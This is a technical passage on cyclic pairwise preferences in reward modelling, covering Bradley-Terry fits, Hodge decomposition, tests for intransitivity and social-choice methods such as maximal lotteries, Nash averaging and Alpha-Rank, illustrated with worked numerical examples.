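Uneven attention alone can't make majority preferences cyclic, because more than half of people still pick the better answer in every pair, although the win rates may no longer fit any Bradley-Terry scores. Adding a default pull can create a cycle. Suppose careful thought would give answers A, B and C the values 2, 1 and 0, and C's confident tone adds a default pull of 0.5 in its favor. B contains a fact that exposes C's error, but A doesn't, so attention is only 0.1 when people compare A with C, and 1 for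 the other pairs. A then beats B with a probability of 73%, B beats C with 62%, and C beats A with 57%. Annotators who checked the facts would recover the true ranking of A, then B, then C.

Xing found cyclic patterns in public votes on chatbots but warns that attention may not be the cause, since pooling votes from different people and on different prompts can also produce cycles.

### The money pump, and whether to correct a cycle

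The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently has C. They would pay a cent to swap C for B, another cent to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They then have C again and three cents less, and would accept the same offers again. If rational preferences can't lead a person to pay for nothing, these preferences aren't rational.

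One reply is that a person who sees the offers coming can stop. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, and each step up earns him money, so he always prefers one more step. Yet he would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with all of it. Each of these preferences seems reasonable, and the man needs a plan to stop somewhere. A defender of transitivity can answer that sticking to the plan means the man must refuse an option he prefers at that moment, so his preferences no longer guide his choice.

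Another reply is that an option may not stay the same when the alternatives change. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites an argument by Butler and Pogrebna that transitivity must hold if each option has a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. But someone might regret turning down B more than turning down C, so that having A is worth less when B was the alternative. A cycle then needn't be a mistake. This reply needs some limit, because if every change of alternatives made a new option, no choices could count as cyclic.

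The argument has less force against groups. Condorcet's voters would also approve each of the three swaps by two votes to one, and so pay to end up with what they started with, although no individual voter has cyclic preferences. The problem comes from voting on one swap at a time, and they can fix it by agreeing on a different procedure without changing their preferences. Training can go wrong in a similar way. If a developer keeps replacing the policy with whichever candidate the judge prefers to the current one, a cyclic judge can lead the developer back to an earlier policy, and every round uses computing time.

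Someone who accepts the money-pump argument will want to correct cycles. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) does this by treating some choices as errors and reversing the less important ones. Those who reject the argument can instead represent the cycles, using a judge that reads both answers or a training method that works directly from pairwise preferences.

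Neither policy suits every source of cycles. When differences are hidden, a true ranking exists and correction makes sense, but reversing the weakest result can produce the wrong ranking. Reversing it works in the example above because the weakest result is C's mistaken win over A. If C's tone were worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, the weakest result would be B's win over C, at 55%, and reversing it would put C, the worst answer, first. Helping annotators check the answers is safer. For a cycle like the adviser's, the developer should add the missing context, in her case the day of the week.

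If a cycle comes from real disagreement between people, any correction overrules a majority. In Condorcet's example, all three majorities are the same size, so the votes give no reason to overrule one instead of another. If the cycle is in a single annotator's choices, the developer can ask the annotator about it. Tversky's participants were almost certain that their own choices were transitive, which suggests that many people would see a cycle as an error and want to fix it. There is a better case for representing the cycle if the annotator sees it and stands by all three choices.

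### Four standards for a better reward model

A developer could call one reward model better than another because it comes closer to a single true ranking, because it reproduces the full table of pairwise preferences more closely, because it trains a better policy, or because its worst failure across people or tasks is smaller. These standards can conflict even when there is no cycle. Suppose that two groups of users would get these benefits from three answers:

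| | Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 0 | 8 | 10 |

If everyone picks the answer that benefits them more, A beats both B and C, and B beats C, with 60% of the votes each time. Reward model R scores A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and reward model S scores them at 0.3, 0.4 and 0. With enough training, a policy optimized for R always writes A, and one optimized for S always writes B.

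| Measure | R | S | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the majority's order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | R |
| Average error in predicted win rates | 31 points | 5 points | S |
| Policy's win rate against the other policy | 60% | 40% | R |
| Policy's average benefit | 6 | 8 | S |
| Policy's benefit to the worse-off group | 0 | 8 | S |

R gets the order right but is far too confident, predicting win rates of 88% to 98% where the true rate is 60%. S gets the order of one pair wrong, but a policy trained on it serves both groups well.

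Closeness to a true ranking is the right standard when such a ranking exists independently of the votes, as it does when one answer contains a hidden error. Majority votes are an unreliable substitute for that ranking. A common requirement is that the reward must reproduce the majority preferences whenever they form a ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that any reward meets this requirement automatically when there is a cycle. A reward model could therefore rank the best answers backward and still meet the requirement because of a single cycle among the worst answers. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, long lists almost always contain a cycle, so the requirement would almost never constrain how a reward model ranks them.

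Matching the full table avoids this problem, because every win rate counts whether or not it belongs to a cycle. Dong and colleagues measure the mismatch by the extra training penalty compared with a model that predicts every win rate exactly. They split this penalty into a part that comes from treating different answers as identical and a part that comes from cycles no score can reproduce. Their example has the same win rates as Condorcet's voters. If the reward model can't distinguish answers A and C, the lowest possible extra penalty is 0.057 per comparison, all of it from treating them as identical. If it can distinguish them, the lowest possible extra penalty is still 0.057, reached by giving all three answers the same score, but all of it now comes from the cycle.

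Dong and colleagues conclude that a more detailed representation of answers can make a reward model worse. In their experiments, which included people's preferences about jokes and sushi, the total mismatch was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A perfectly fitted reward model would ignore any detail that increased the total, so the increase presumably comes from imperfect fitting. This standard also has a more basic weakness, because a model can match the table by copying people's inattention and their taste for a confident tone.

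Halpern and colleagues argue that a reward model matters only through the policy it produces, and that a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy that shares them. One reason is that training magnifies small differences in reward. If λ is the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If a policy starts out writing only A and B, equally often, S's small lead for B gives B a probability of 52% when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 0.02. Which of two reward models is better may therefore depend on λ. Judging a reward model by its policy also leaves open how to grade the policy, and in the table above R wins by one measure and S by another.

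The worst-case standard helps account for differences that don't show up in comparisons. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a benefit of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The votes split evenly and the averages are equal, but the first answer is better for the people who do worst. A related measure, distortion, accounts for uncertainty about the benefits themselves. It is the largest possible ratio of the best policy's average benefit to the actual policy's, across all the benefits that could have produced the votes.

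Halpern and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with their benefits, which lie between 0 and 1, multiplied by a number $k$. They report that for large $k$, Bradley-Terry training without a KL penalty can have a distortion of about $k$ or more, while no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about $k/2$. The drawback of any worst-case standard is that one small group or rare task can decide the choice, even if that leaves everyone else much worse off.

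Condorcet's cycle has no majority ranking to match, and equal scores fit the full table best. If a policy starts out writing the three answers equally often, training with equal scores leaves it unchanged, and it wins half of its comparisons with any single answer. If a reward model scored A slightly higher than the others, enough training would produce a policy that always writes A and loses to C by two votes to one. Both the scoring error and the policy's losses are much smaller when the cycle is weak. If each answer beat the next with only 51% of the votes, equal scores would be off by one percentage point per pair instead of 17, and a policy that always wrote A would lose only 51% of its comparisons with C.

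## Measuring how cyclic a set of comparisons is

Weak cycles do little harm, so a developer needs to know how cyclic the results are, not just whether they contain a cycle. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows how to split any set of pairwise results into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part. Mathematicians call this split a Hodge decomposition.

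### Splitting the margins

Suppose that reward model A wins 60% of its contests with B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 80% against A. The margins are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If each margin were a difference between two scores, the three would cancel out around the loop:

$$(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0$$

They add up to 1.2 instead. The decomposition divides this total equally among the three pairs, and scores account for the rest:

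| Pair | Margin | Cyclic part | Part from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B over C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C over A | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The last column adds up to zero and matches scores of 0 for A and 0.2 for B and C. No other scores come closer to the original margins in total squared error. Jiang and colleagues show that when every pair has the same number of comparisons, each item's score is the average of its row in the margin matrix. That gives −0.13 for A and 0.07 for B and C, so A is again 0.2 below the other two.

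The cyclic share compares the squares of the cyclic part with the squares of the margins:

$$\text{cyclic share} = \frac{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^2}{0.2^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.6^2} = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 86\%$$

The part from scores makes up the other 14%. For three items, a shortcut follows from a formula in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (Luo and Liu, 2026). The cyclic share is the square of the total margin around the loop, divided by three times the sum of the squared margins. Here that is 1.44/1.68, or 86% again.

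The share doesn't measure how large the cyclic part is. Condorcet's three voters and a cycle of 51% win rates both have a share of 100%, but the cyclic part on each pair is 0.33 for the voters and 0.02 for the 51% cycle. Because of the 200% limit on the win rates around a loop, a mixture of consistent rankings can't have a cyclic part above one third. The three reward models above have a cyclic part of 0.4, so no mixture of rankings could produce their win rates exactly.

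*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) applied the decomposition to AI agents. Its data included two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and another program, Zen. The first version of AlphaGo won 70% of its games against the second, the second won all its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% against the first. These margins have a cyclic share of 71%. Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on the scale used in chess, predicted the wrong winner for two of the three pairs. The paper then gave each program two extra numbers to represent cyclic relations, and the extended ratings predicted all three winners.

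The decomposition also works when some pairs are missing, but the missing pairs can hide cycles. If a developer compares every reward model only with a single baseline, the results contain no loops, and scores will fit them perfectly whatever the true preferences are. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves that its tests can't detect any lack of fit in such a design. Missing pairs can also leave a loop of, for example, six items with no comparisons across it. The results can then be inconsistent around the loop even though every complete triple is consistent. Jiang and colleagues measure this inconsistency separately from inconsistency within triples. They suggest that if nearly all the inconsistency is within triples, the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items may be unreliable while the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th can still be trusted.

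### What a Bradley-Terry fit does with the cyclic part

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of winning, not the margin. Balduzzi et al. and Xing both prove that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a set of win rates exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. For example, scores of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 give log-odds of 1, 1 and 2, which cancel around the loop (1 + 1 − 2 = 0). The margins are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which don't quite cancel, so their cyclic share is about 1% even though the model holds exactly.

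Log-odds are therefore the better scale for testing the Bradley-Terry model, but they become infinite when one side wins every contest. Xing avoids this by adding half a win to each side. The choice of scale often makes little difference. For the win rates of 60%, 70% and 80%, the cyclic share is 83% on log-odds and 86% on margins.

A developer can fit Bradley-Terry scores whether or not the loops cancel. If every pair has equally many contests, the fitted scores are the ones that correctly predict each item's total wins, as Balduzzi and colleagues show. The cyclic part of the margins adds as much to each item's wins as to its losses, so it doesn't affect these totals or the fit. Xing describes the same thing on the log-odds scale. When all the win rates are fairly close to 50%, the fit is approximately a projection, meaning that it picks the scores whose differences are closest to the log-odds,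 with more weight on pairs that have more comparisons.

Discarding the cyclic part can change the ranking even when there is no cycle. In Xing's example, careful thought would give answers A, B and C the values 2, 1 and 0, but people notice B's advantage over C much more easily than the other differences. For some small positive number $e$, the log-odds are $e$ for A over B, $e$ for A over C, and $5e$ for B over C. Every majority is correct. Now fit scores to equally many comparisons of each pair, with C's score fixed at zero. The score differences for A must add up to its total log-odds, and likewise for B:

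$$2r_A - r_B = e + e = 2e$$
$$2r_B - r_A = -e + 5e = 4e$$

The solution is $r_A = \tfrac{8}{3}e$ and $r_B = \tfrac{10}{3}e$, so the fit ranks B above A.

If $e$ is 0.4, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but 88% against C, an average of 64%. B's large win over C, the weakest answer, outweighs its loss to A, the best one, so the exact Bradley-Terry fit gives A a 47% chance of beating B, although people choose A 60% of the time.

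More votes wouldn't correct this, because the example already uses the true win rates, but a different mix of votes could. By the same approximation, A comes out first if it is compared with B more than twice as often as each of the other two pairs is compared. So the answer that a reward model scores highest can depend on which comparisons the developer happened to collect.

Xing also estimates how much accuracy the scores lose. The extra training penalty per comparison is about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part of the log-odds. For Condorcet's voters, the estimate is 0.060, close to the exact value of 0.057 in Dong and colleagues' example.

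### Inconsistency without a cycle

Xing's example has a clear majority ranking, yet no Bradley-Terry scores fit it. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out three standard levels of consistency that help explain how this can happen. Suppose A wins at least half its contests with B, and B wins at least half its contests with C.

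- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to win at least half its contests with C.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least the smaller of the other two win rates.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of the two.

If the weak condition holds for every three items, the majorities contain no cycles and form a ranking, possibly with ties. The strong condition must hold under the Bradley-Terry model, and under any other model where each item has one score and a larger gap in scores never lowers the higher-scored item's chance of winning.

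In the following table A wins 60% against B and B wins 70% against C, and only A's win rate against C changes:

| A's win rate against C | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Cyclic share of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | holds | holds | holds | 0% |
| 65% | fails | holds | holds | 10% |
| 55% | fails | fails | holds | 40% |
| 20% | fails | fails | fails | 86% |

The last row is the cycle from the start of the section. In the two middle rows, the majorities fit the ranking A, B, C, but A beats C less often than B does.

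The cyclic share alone doesn't show which condition fails. If A always beats B, B always beats C and A always beats C, all three conditions hold, but the cyclic share of the margins is 11%. The share isn't zero because margins of 1 for A over B and for B over C would imply a margin of 2 for A over C, and a margin can't be larger than 1. This share is slightly higher than the one in the second row of the table, where the strong condition fails.

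The oldest test, which Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940, counts the triples whose majorities form a cycle. It can detect only violations of the weak condition, and it treats a 51% win rate the same as a 99% one. Singh and Davidov instead measure how far the results are from the best-fitting scores and check whether noise could explain the distance. Their test uses the size of each win and can detect inconsistency that produces no cycle. They simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and a cyclic part in two of the 4,060 triples. Their test detected it in 82% of the simulations, while counting cyclic triples did so in 8%, barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms.

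A poor fit on one scale doesn't rule out a good fit on another. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, therefore test the strong condition directly. They order the items by average win rate, then measure how far the first item's win rate against the third falls short of the larger of the other two win rates (first against second and second against third). In the 55% row above, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. They average the shortfall over all triples and compare the result with simulated data. Okahara and colleagues use a Bayesian method that gives the probability that each of the three conditions holds, instead of a separate verdict on each.

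The right test depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer who only wants the winner of a set of head-to-head contests can tolerate failures of the strong condition, as long as the majorities form a ranking. But those failures matter if the developer plans to fit scores, because the fit may put the wrong item first.

### How often chance produces a cycle

Larger samples make the cyclic part smaller, but three equally good items still have a 25% chance of forming a cycle because the leader in each pair remains random.

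A consistent ranking of three items is also weak evidence, since chance produces one 75% of the time. In an example from Luo and Liu, the probability that every triple is consistent by chance falls to 4% with eleven triples that share one item.

Chance can also produce a large cyclic share. Ten reward models have 45 pairs, but their scores provide only nine independent differences, which leaves 36 dimensions for cycles. A result of Luo and Liu implies that if the margins are pure noise of equal size, the average cyclic share is 36/45, or 80%. With three reward models it is one third. A share of 80% among ten similar reward models may therefore be due to chance. Even a share of 10% could be strong evidence of inconsistency if the reward models differ widely in quality and the samples are large.

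Small samples make the individual win rates unreliable too. A reward model that wins six contests out of ten has shown very little, since a fair coin gives six or more heads 38% of the time. Suppose a developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, using a one-sided test. The number of contests needed rises quickly as the lead shrinks:

| True win rate | Contests needed |
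|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 620 |
| 51% | about 15,500 |

Establishing a cycle takes more contests than establishing a single lead, because the tests have to confirm all three leads. If each true win rate is 55% and each pair has 620 contests, the chance that all three tests succeed is 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 960 contests per pair, or nearly 2,900 in total.

### Testing the cyclic share against a fitted ranking

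Instead of testing each pair separately, a developer can check whether the whole set of results is more cyclic than a true ranking would produce with the same number of contests. The usual method is a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model. Xing's version has four steps:

1. Calculate the log-odds for every pair with enough contests, at least 100 in the main analysis, and find their cyclic share.
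2. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the same results.
3. For each pair, simulate as many contests as really took place, using the fitted chance of winning, and calculate the cyclic share again. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Count how often the simulated share is at least as large as the real one. This fraction is the p-value.

This test is the basis for Xing's finding of cyclic patterns in public votes on chatbots.

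As an example, suppose the three reward models from the start of the section had ten contests per pair, and A beat B 6 to 4, B beat C 7 to 3, and C beat A 8 to 2. A won 8 of its 20 contests, and B and C won 11 each. The fitted scores are equal for B and C and give A a 40% chance of beating either one.

This calculation uses the size of the cyclic part instead of its share to keep the arithmetic simple. The size is the average margin around the loop, and 0.4 means that 21 of the 30 contests went in the loop's direction, compared with the 15 that the fitted model predicts. Under that model, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 4% of the time, so there is some evidence that no set of scores fits.

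The same 30 contests are much weaker evidence of a cycle than they are against the Bradley-Terry model. A cycle also requires that A would win more than half of a long series against B, and a lead of 6 to 4 could easily be luck. If B would actually win 51% of that series, and the other two leads are real, the reward models have a consistent order, with B first, C second and A third.

A developer who searches for cycles will also find some by luck. Ten reward models form 120 triples, and a test with a 4% false-alarm rate would flag about five as cyclic even if a ranking existed. Testing the whole table at once avoids this problem but can miss a cycle that involves only a few items. Singh and Davidov prove that if the number of cyclic triples grows more slowly than the number of items, a test of the whole table eventually can't detect them. They recommend testing a smaller group of suspected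 items, which for a developer would naturally be the leading candidates. To keep the false-alarm rate correct, the developer should choose the group before seeing the results or test it on new data.

Leaving out pairs with few comparisons can also make a cyclic part easier to detect. In one of Singh and Davidov's simulations with very uneven numbers of comparisons, using only pairs with at least ten comparisons raised the chance of detection from 11% to 68%.

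The bootstrap can give false alarms when contests aren't independent, for example because many use similar prompts. Luo and Liu showed this problem in a related test, which checks whether items differ at all. They simulated 18 equally good items, with nine comparisons for each of 54 pairs and a slight correlation (0.10) between comparisons of the same pair. A test that assumed independence found differences in 59% of the simulations instead of 5%. Xing's bootstrap also assumes independence, so correlated votes could inflate its evidence of a cyclic part.

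Luo and Liu's own test treats all the comparisons of a pair as one observation, which kept false alarms near 5%. But it is less likely to detect real differences. In a simulation with no correlation, it detected them 52% of the time, compared with 70% for the test that assumed independence.

Xing's bootstrap also tests the Bradley-Terry formula in particular, so it can reject a set of results that some other scoring model would fit. Chawla and colleagues replace the formula with a curve that can take any shape, provided it never falls as the gap between two items' average win rates grows. They fit this curve to the data and simulate 1,000 new datasets from it. This covers many more scoring models, but average win rates are only an approximate substitute for scores, and a worse one when the scores are widely spread.

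Even a correct rejection can come from pooling different situations, as with the student whose favorite meeting place depended on the day of the week. Chawla and colleagues checked for this by repeating their test separately for each prompt wording and each option order. The language models' choices still violated the strong condition more than noise would explain.

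## Methods for choosing from a population that contains cycles

When the leading reward models beat one another in a cycle, a developer still has to choose one or decide how to combine them. Several methods from game theory and voting theory can help, and most need only the margin matrix. An example is the cycle from the previous section, in which A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.6.

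### The margin matrix as a game

Imagine two players who each secretly pick one of the three reward models. The two picks then compete, and the first player's payoff is the margin of their pick over the other player's:

| First player picks | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| C | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, since one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who always picks A will lose heavily to an opponent who notices and picks C, and always picking B or C has the same problem. It is safer to pick at random. If the probabilities are $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, the player wants an average payoff of at least zero against anything the opponent might pick:

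$$\text{against A: } 0.6\,p_C - 0.2\,p_B \ge 0$$
$$\text{against B: } 0.2\,p_A - 0.4\,p_C \ge 0$$
$$\text{against C: } 0.4\,p_B - 0.6\,p_A \ge 0$$

The only probabilities that satisfy all three conditions are 1/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. They are an equilibrium because if both players use them, neither can gain by switching.

Voting theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, credit the idea to Kreweras, who proposed it in the 1960s, and note that other researchers have rediscovered it many times under different names. Every margin matrix $M$ has at least one maximal lottery, and a computer can find it quickly by linear programming. If one player uses the mixture $p$ and the other uses $q$, the first player's win rate is

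$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, p^\top M q$$

A maximal lottery therefore wins at least half of its contests, on average, against any single item or mixture of items. In the example, B alone wins only 40% of its contests against A. The bipartisan set, which Khalaf and colleagues treat as a top tier, consists of every item with a positive probability in at least one maximal lottery. In this case, the set contains all three reward models.

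### Why the average margin gives a different answer

By average margin, B and C tie for first at 0.07 and A comes last at −0.13. The maximal lottery also gives B the most weight, but it gives C half as much weight as A.

The average margin weights every opponent equally, so C's big win over A counts in full. The game weights each opponent by how often a good player would pick it, and the most common pick is B, which beats C. Against the equilibrium mixture, C gains 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 from meeting A and loses 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 from meeting B, so it breaks even, as A and B do.

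The weights are a poor measure of quality. In a cycle of three, each item's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C's weight is only 17% because the margin between A and B is small. If C improves and beats A by 0.8 instead of 0.6, its average margin rises to 0.13, which puts it alone in first place, but its weight in the maximal lottery falls to 14%. C is in the mixture only to offset B's losses to A, and when C beats A by more, a smaller share of C is enough.

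### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, the rating method of Balduzzi and colleagues, uses the same game but with log-odds instead of margins as payoffs. This changes the weights in the example only slightly, to 32%, 53% and 15%. Each item's rating is its average payoff against the equilibrium mixture. Every item with a positive weight gets zero, the highest possible rating, so A, B and C tie. A tie makes more sense than ranking the three by their weights, given what happens to C's weight when C improves.

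Some games have many equilibria. If X and Y tie with each other and beat everything else, any mixture of X and Y is an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, meaning the most even one, and prove that it is always unique. In this example, it gives X and Y half the weight each. When scores reproduce the log-odds exactly, this rule puts all the weight on the item with the highest score, or splits it evenly if several items tie for first. When every item's average is zero, as with Condorcet's three voters, the rule gives every item the same weight.

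A second version of the method rates AI agents by their scores on tasks. One player picks an agent, the other picks a task, and the first player's payoff is the agent's score, so the second player looks for tasks on which the likely agents do badly. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example that shows why someone might want this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Near-copy of task 3 | New average |
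|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

Adding a minor variant of task 3 reverses the ranking by average score but does not change the equilibrium of the game. In that equilibrium, the first player picks agent A 61% of the time and agent C 39%, while the second player picks task 1 70% of the time and task 3 30%. On that mixture of tasks, A and C both average 85.06 and B averages 85.00.

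When Balduzzi and colleagues applied this version to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human player tied for first with the best programs. They suggest that programs had appeared better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited programs.

### Condorcet winners and clones

A method is Condorcet consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Maximal lotteries are Condorcet consistent. In the example where a candidate D beat each of Condorcet's original three by two votes to one, the maximal lottery puts all its weight on D, despite the cycle among the other three. Choosing the candidate with the highest average margin is not Condorcet consistent. In Xing's example, A beat both B and C, so the maximal lottery picks A, but B had the highest average margin.

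Whether that is an advantage depends on how much the size of a win matters. A reward model that wins 51% of its contests against each of the others gets all the weight, even if the runner-up wins 95% of its contests against each of the remaining models.

A method is clone invariant if adding copies of an item doesn't affect the other items. This matters because developers often release several versions of the same model. The next table shows what copies do to the average margins in the cycle of A, B and C:

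| Entrants | A's average | B's average | C's average | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | −0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | B and C |
| One extra copy of A | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | C |
| One extra copy of C | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | B |
| Four extra copies of B | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.20 | A |

Any of the three can come first if someone adds the right copies. The maximal lottery gives A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6 regardless of the copies, which share the original's weight. With four extra copies of B, for example, each of the five Bs could get 10%.

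Copies of an agent can distort Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings, just as they can distort the average margin. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time, and all three have equal Elo ratings. Adding a copy of the third agent puts the second 126 points above the first, although the first still wins 90% of their games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* gives an example without a cycle, in which agent A beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time, and B beats C 52% of the time. With ten copies of B in the population, Elo gives A only a 63% chance of beating C.

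Real variants are rarely exact copies. Khalaf and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries also withstand the addition of weaker variants, which do no better than the original against any opponent. An old checkpoint of a reward model would often be such a variant.

Exact ties are an exception for the maximum-entropy rule. If X and Y tie and beat everything else, the rule gives them half each. If a copy of X enters, the most even mixture gives each of the three one-third, so X and its copy together hold two-thirds. Exact ties are rare in large samples, but the same problem becomes serious in games with more than two players.

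### Voting rules applied to agents

Voting theory has other ways to break a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, which treats tasks as voters, compares nine voting rules. Five of them are useful to set beside the maximal lottery:

- The Borda count, which came up earlier in connection with Bradley-Terry training, gives the same order as the average margin if every task ranks every agent.
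- Copeland's rule counts how many opponents an agent beats head to head, with half a point for a tie.
- The Kemeny-Young rule tries every possible ranking and picks the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes.
- Ranked pairs accepts the head-to-head wins from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle.
- The Schulze rule looks for chains of wins from one agent to another and treats each chain as being as strong as its weakest win. It ranks X above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain back.

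The table shows their results for the cycle of A, B and C, along with three properties:

| Rule | Result for the cycle | Condorcet consistent | Clone invariant | Population consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | B and C tie, then A | no | no | yes |
| Copeland | three-way tie | yes | no | no |
| Kemeny-Young | B, C, A | yes | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A | yes | yes | no |
| Schulze | B, C, A | yes | yes | no |
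| Maximal lottery | B 1/2, A 1/3, C 1/6 | yes | yes | yes |

Kemeny-Young, ranked pairs and Schulze all overrule the weakest result, A's win over B. This can be a mistake when people overlook differences between answers.

Population consistency means that if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, the combined group chooses it too. For example, if the same reward model wins on math prompts and on chat prompts, a developer might expect it to win on the combined set. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule without randomness can be both Condorcet consistent and population consistent. Maximal lotteries satisfy both conditions by leaving the final choice to chance. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* recommends them for evaluation partly for this reason.

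The two properties can conflict even in ordinary results. In the paper's example, three athletes, A, B and C, compete in five events. A finishes ahead of B in four events, while C finishes ahead of A in three and ahead of B in three. C is the Condorcet winner, but A and C tie under the Borda count and have the same Elo rating.

A maximal lottery gives a set of winners, so a developer who wants a full ranking has to extend it. The paper finds the maximal lottery, removes every agent with positive probability, and repeats the process on the rest, so that each round produces one level of the ranking. It applied this method to 25 language models on the eight tasks of the AgentBench benchmark. GPT-4 beat every other model head to head, and each of the next five beat all the models below it. Below them, two models shared a level, with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.43. The levels seem informative,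 but the order within a level depends on these probabilities, so improving could lower a model's place within its level.

The paper tested how well different rules predict new results, using 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. It ranked the players on most of the games and predicted the finishing order in the others. Copeland's rule did best and clearly beat Elo, while Borda did worse than Elo. This suggests that counting the opponents an agent beats can be useful even though it discards the margins. However, the comparison didn't include maximal lotteries, and predicting the outcome of a board game is a different task from choosing an overseer.

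### Alpha-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks items using a model of evolution. In the simplest version, every member of a population starts with the same item, for example reward model A. Occasionally one member switches to another item at random. The new item then either spreads through the population or dies out, and the better it does against the existing item, the more likely it is to spread. Over a long enough run, the population spends a fixed share of its time on each item, and *α-Rank* ranks the items by those shares.

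In the example, a population using A eventually switches to C, which beats it, then to B, then back to A. How long it stays with each item depends on how badly that item loses. Suppose for simplicity that a newcomer's chance of taking over is proportional to its winning margin, and that a losing newcomer never takes over. The population leaves A soonest, because A loses to C by 0.6. It stays longest with B, which loses to A by only 0.2. Overall, it spends 18% of the time with A, 55% with B and 27% with C.

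A setting called α determines how strongly the chance of a takeover depends on the payoffs. Omidshafiei and colleagues set it high because their theoretical results apply in that limit. Almost any newcomer that wins, by any margin, then takes over, and each of the three items in the cycle gets a third of the time. With a lower α, B can be the clear winner.

The main advantage of Alpha-Rank is that it also works for games with more than two players, or where one player's gain isn't another's loss. Such games can have many equilibria, and finding even one can take impractically long. Alpha-Rank gives a single answer, in computing time that grows only polynomially with the number of combinations of picks. This advantage matters less for contests between pairs of reward models, because they form a two-player zero-sum game, in which an equilibrium is easy to find.

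Alpha-Rank also isn't clone invariant. If a copy of A enters the cycle and α is high, a population using B has twice the chance of meeting a newcomer that beats it. B's share falls from 33% to 20%, while C's rises to 40%.

Small samples can also change the result. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out that the true payoffs are rarely known, so evaluators have to estimate them from a limited number of contests. When α is high, the result depends only on which candidate in each pair wins more often. If B really wins 51% of its contests with A but the sample shows A ahead, the result changes from B as the sole winner to a three-way tie.

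### A game between prompts and models

Copies of prompts can distort a comparison, just as copies of models can. On a public leaderboard where users write the prompts, many similar prompts can raise the rating of whichever model handles them well. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) addresses both kinds of copy with a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model. A judge compares the models' answers.

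The king's payoff runs from −1 to 1, depending on how strongly the judge prefers the king's model. The rebel's payoff is the negative of this, except that the rebel gets −1 for picking the same model as the king. The player who picks the prompt gets a higher payoff the more strongly the judge prefers either model, which rewards prompts that separate the models.

The rating of a pick is the change in payoff from switching to it while the other players stay at the equilibrium:

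$$\text{rating of } a = u(a, \text{ others at equilibrium}) - u(\text{equilibrium})$$

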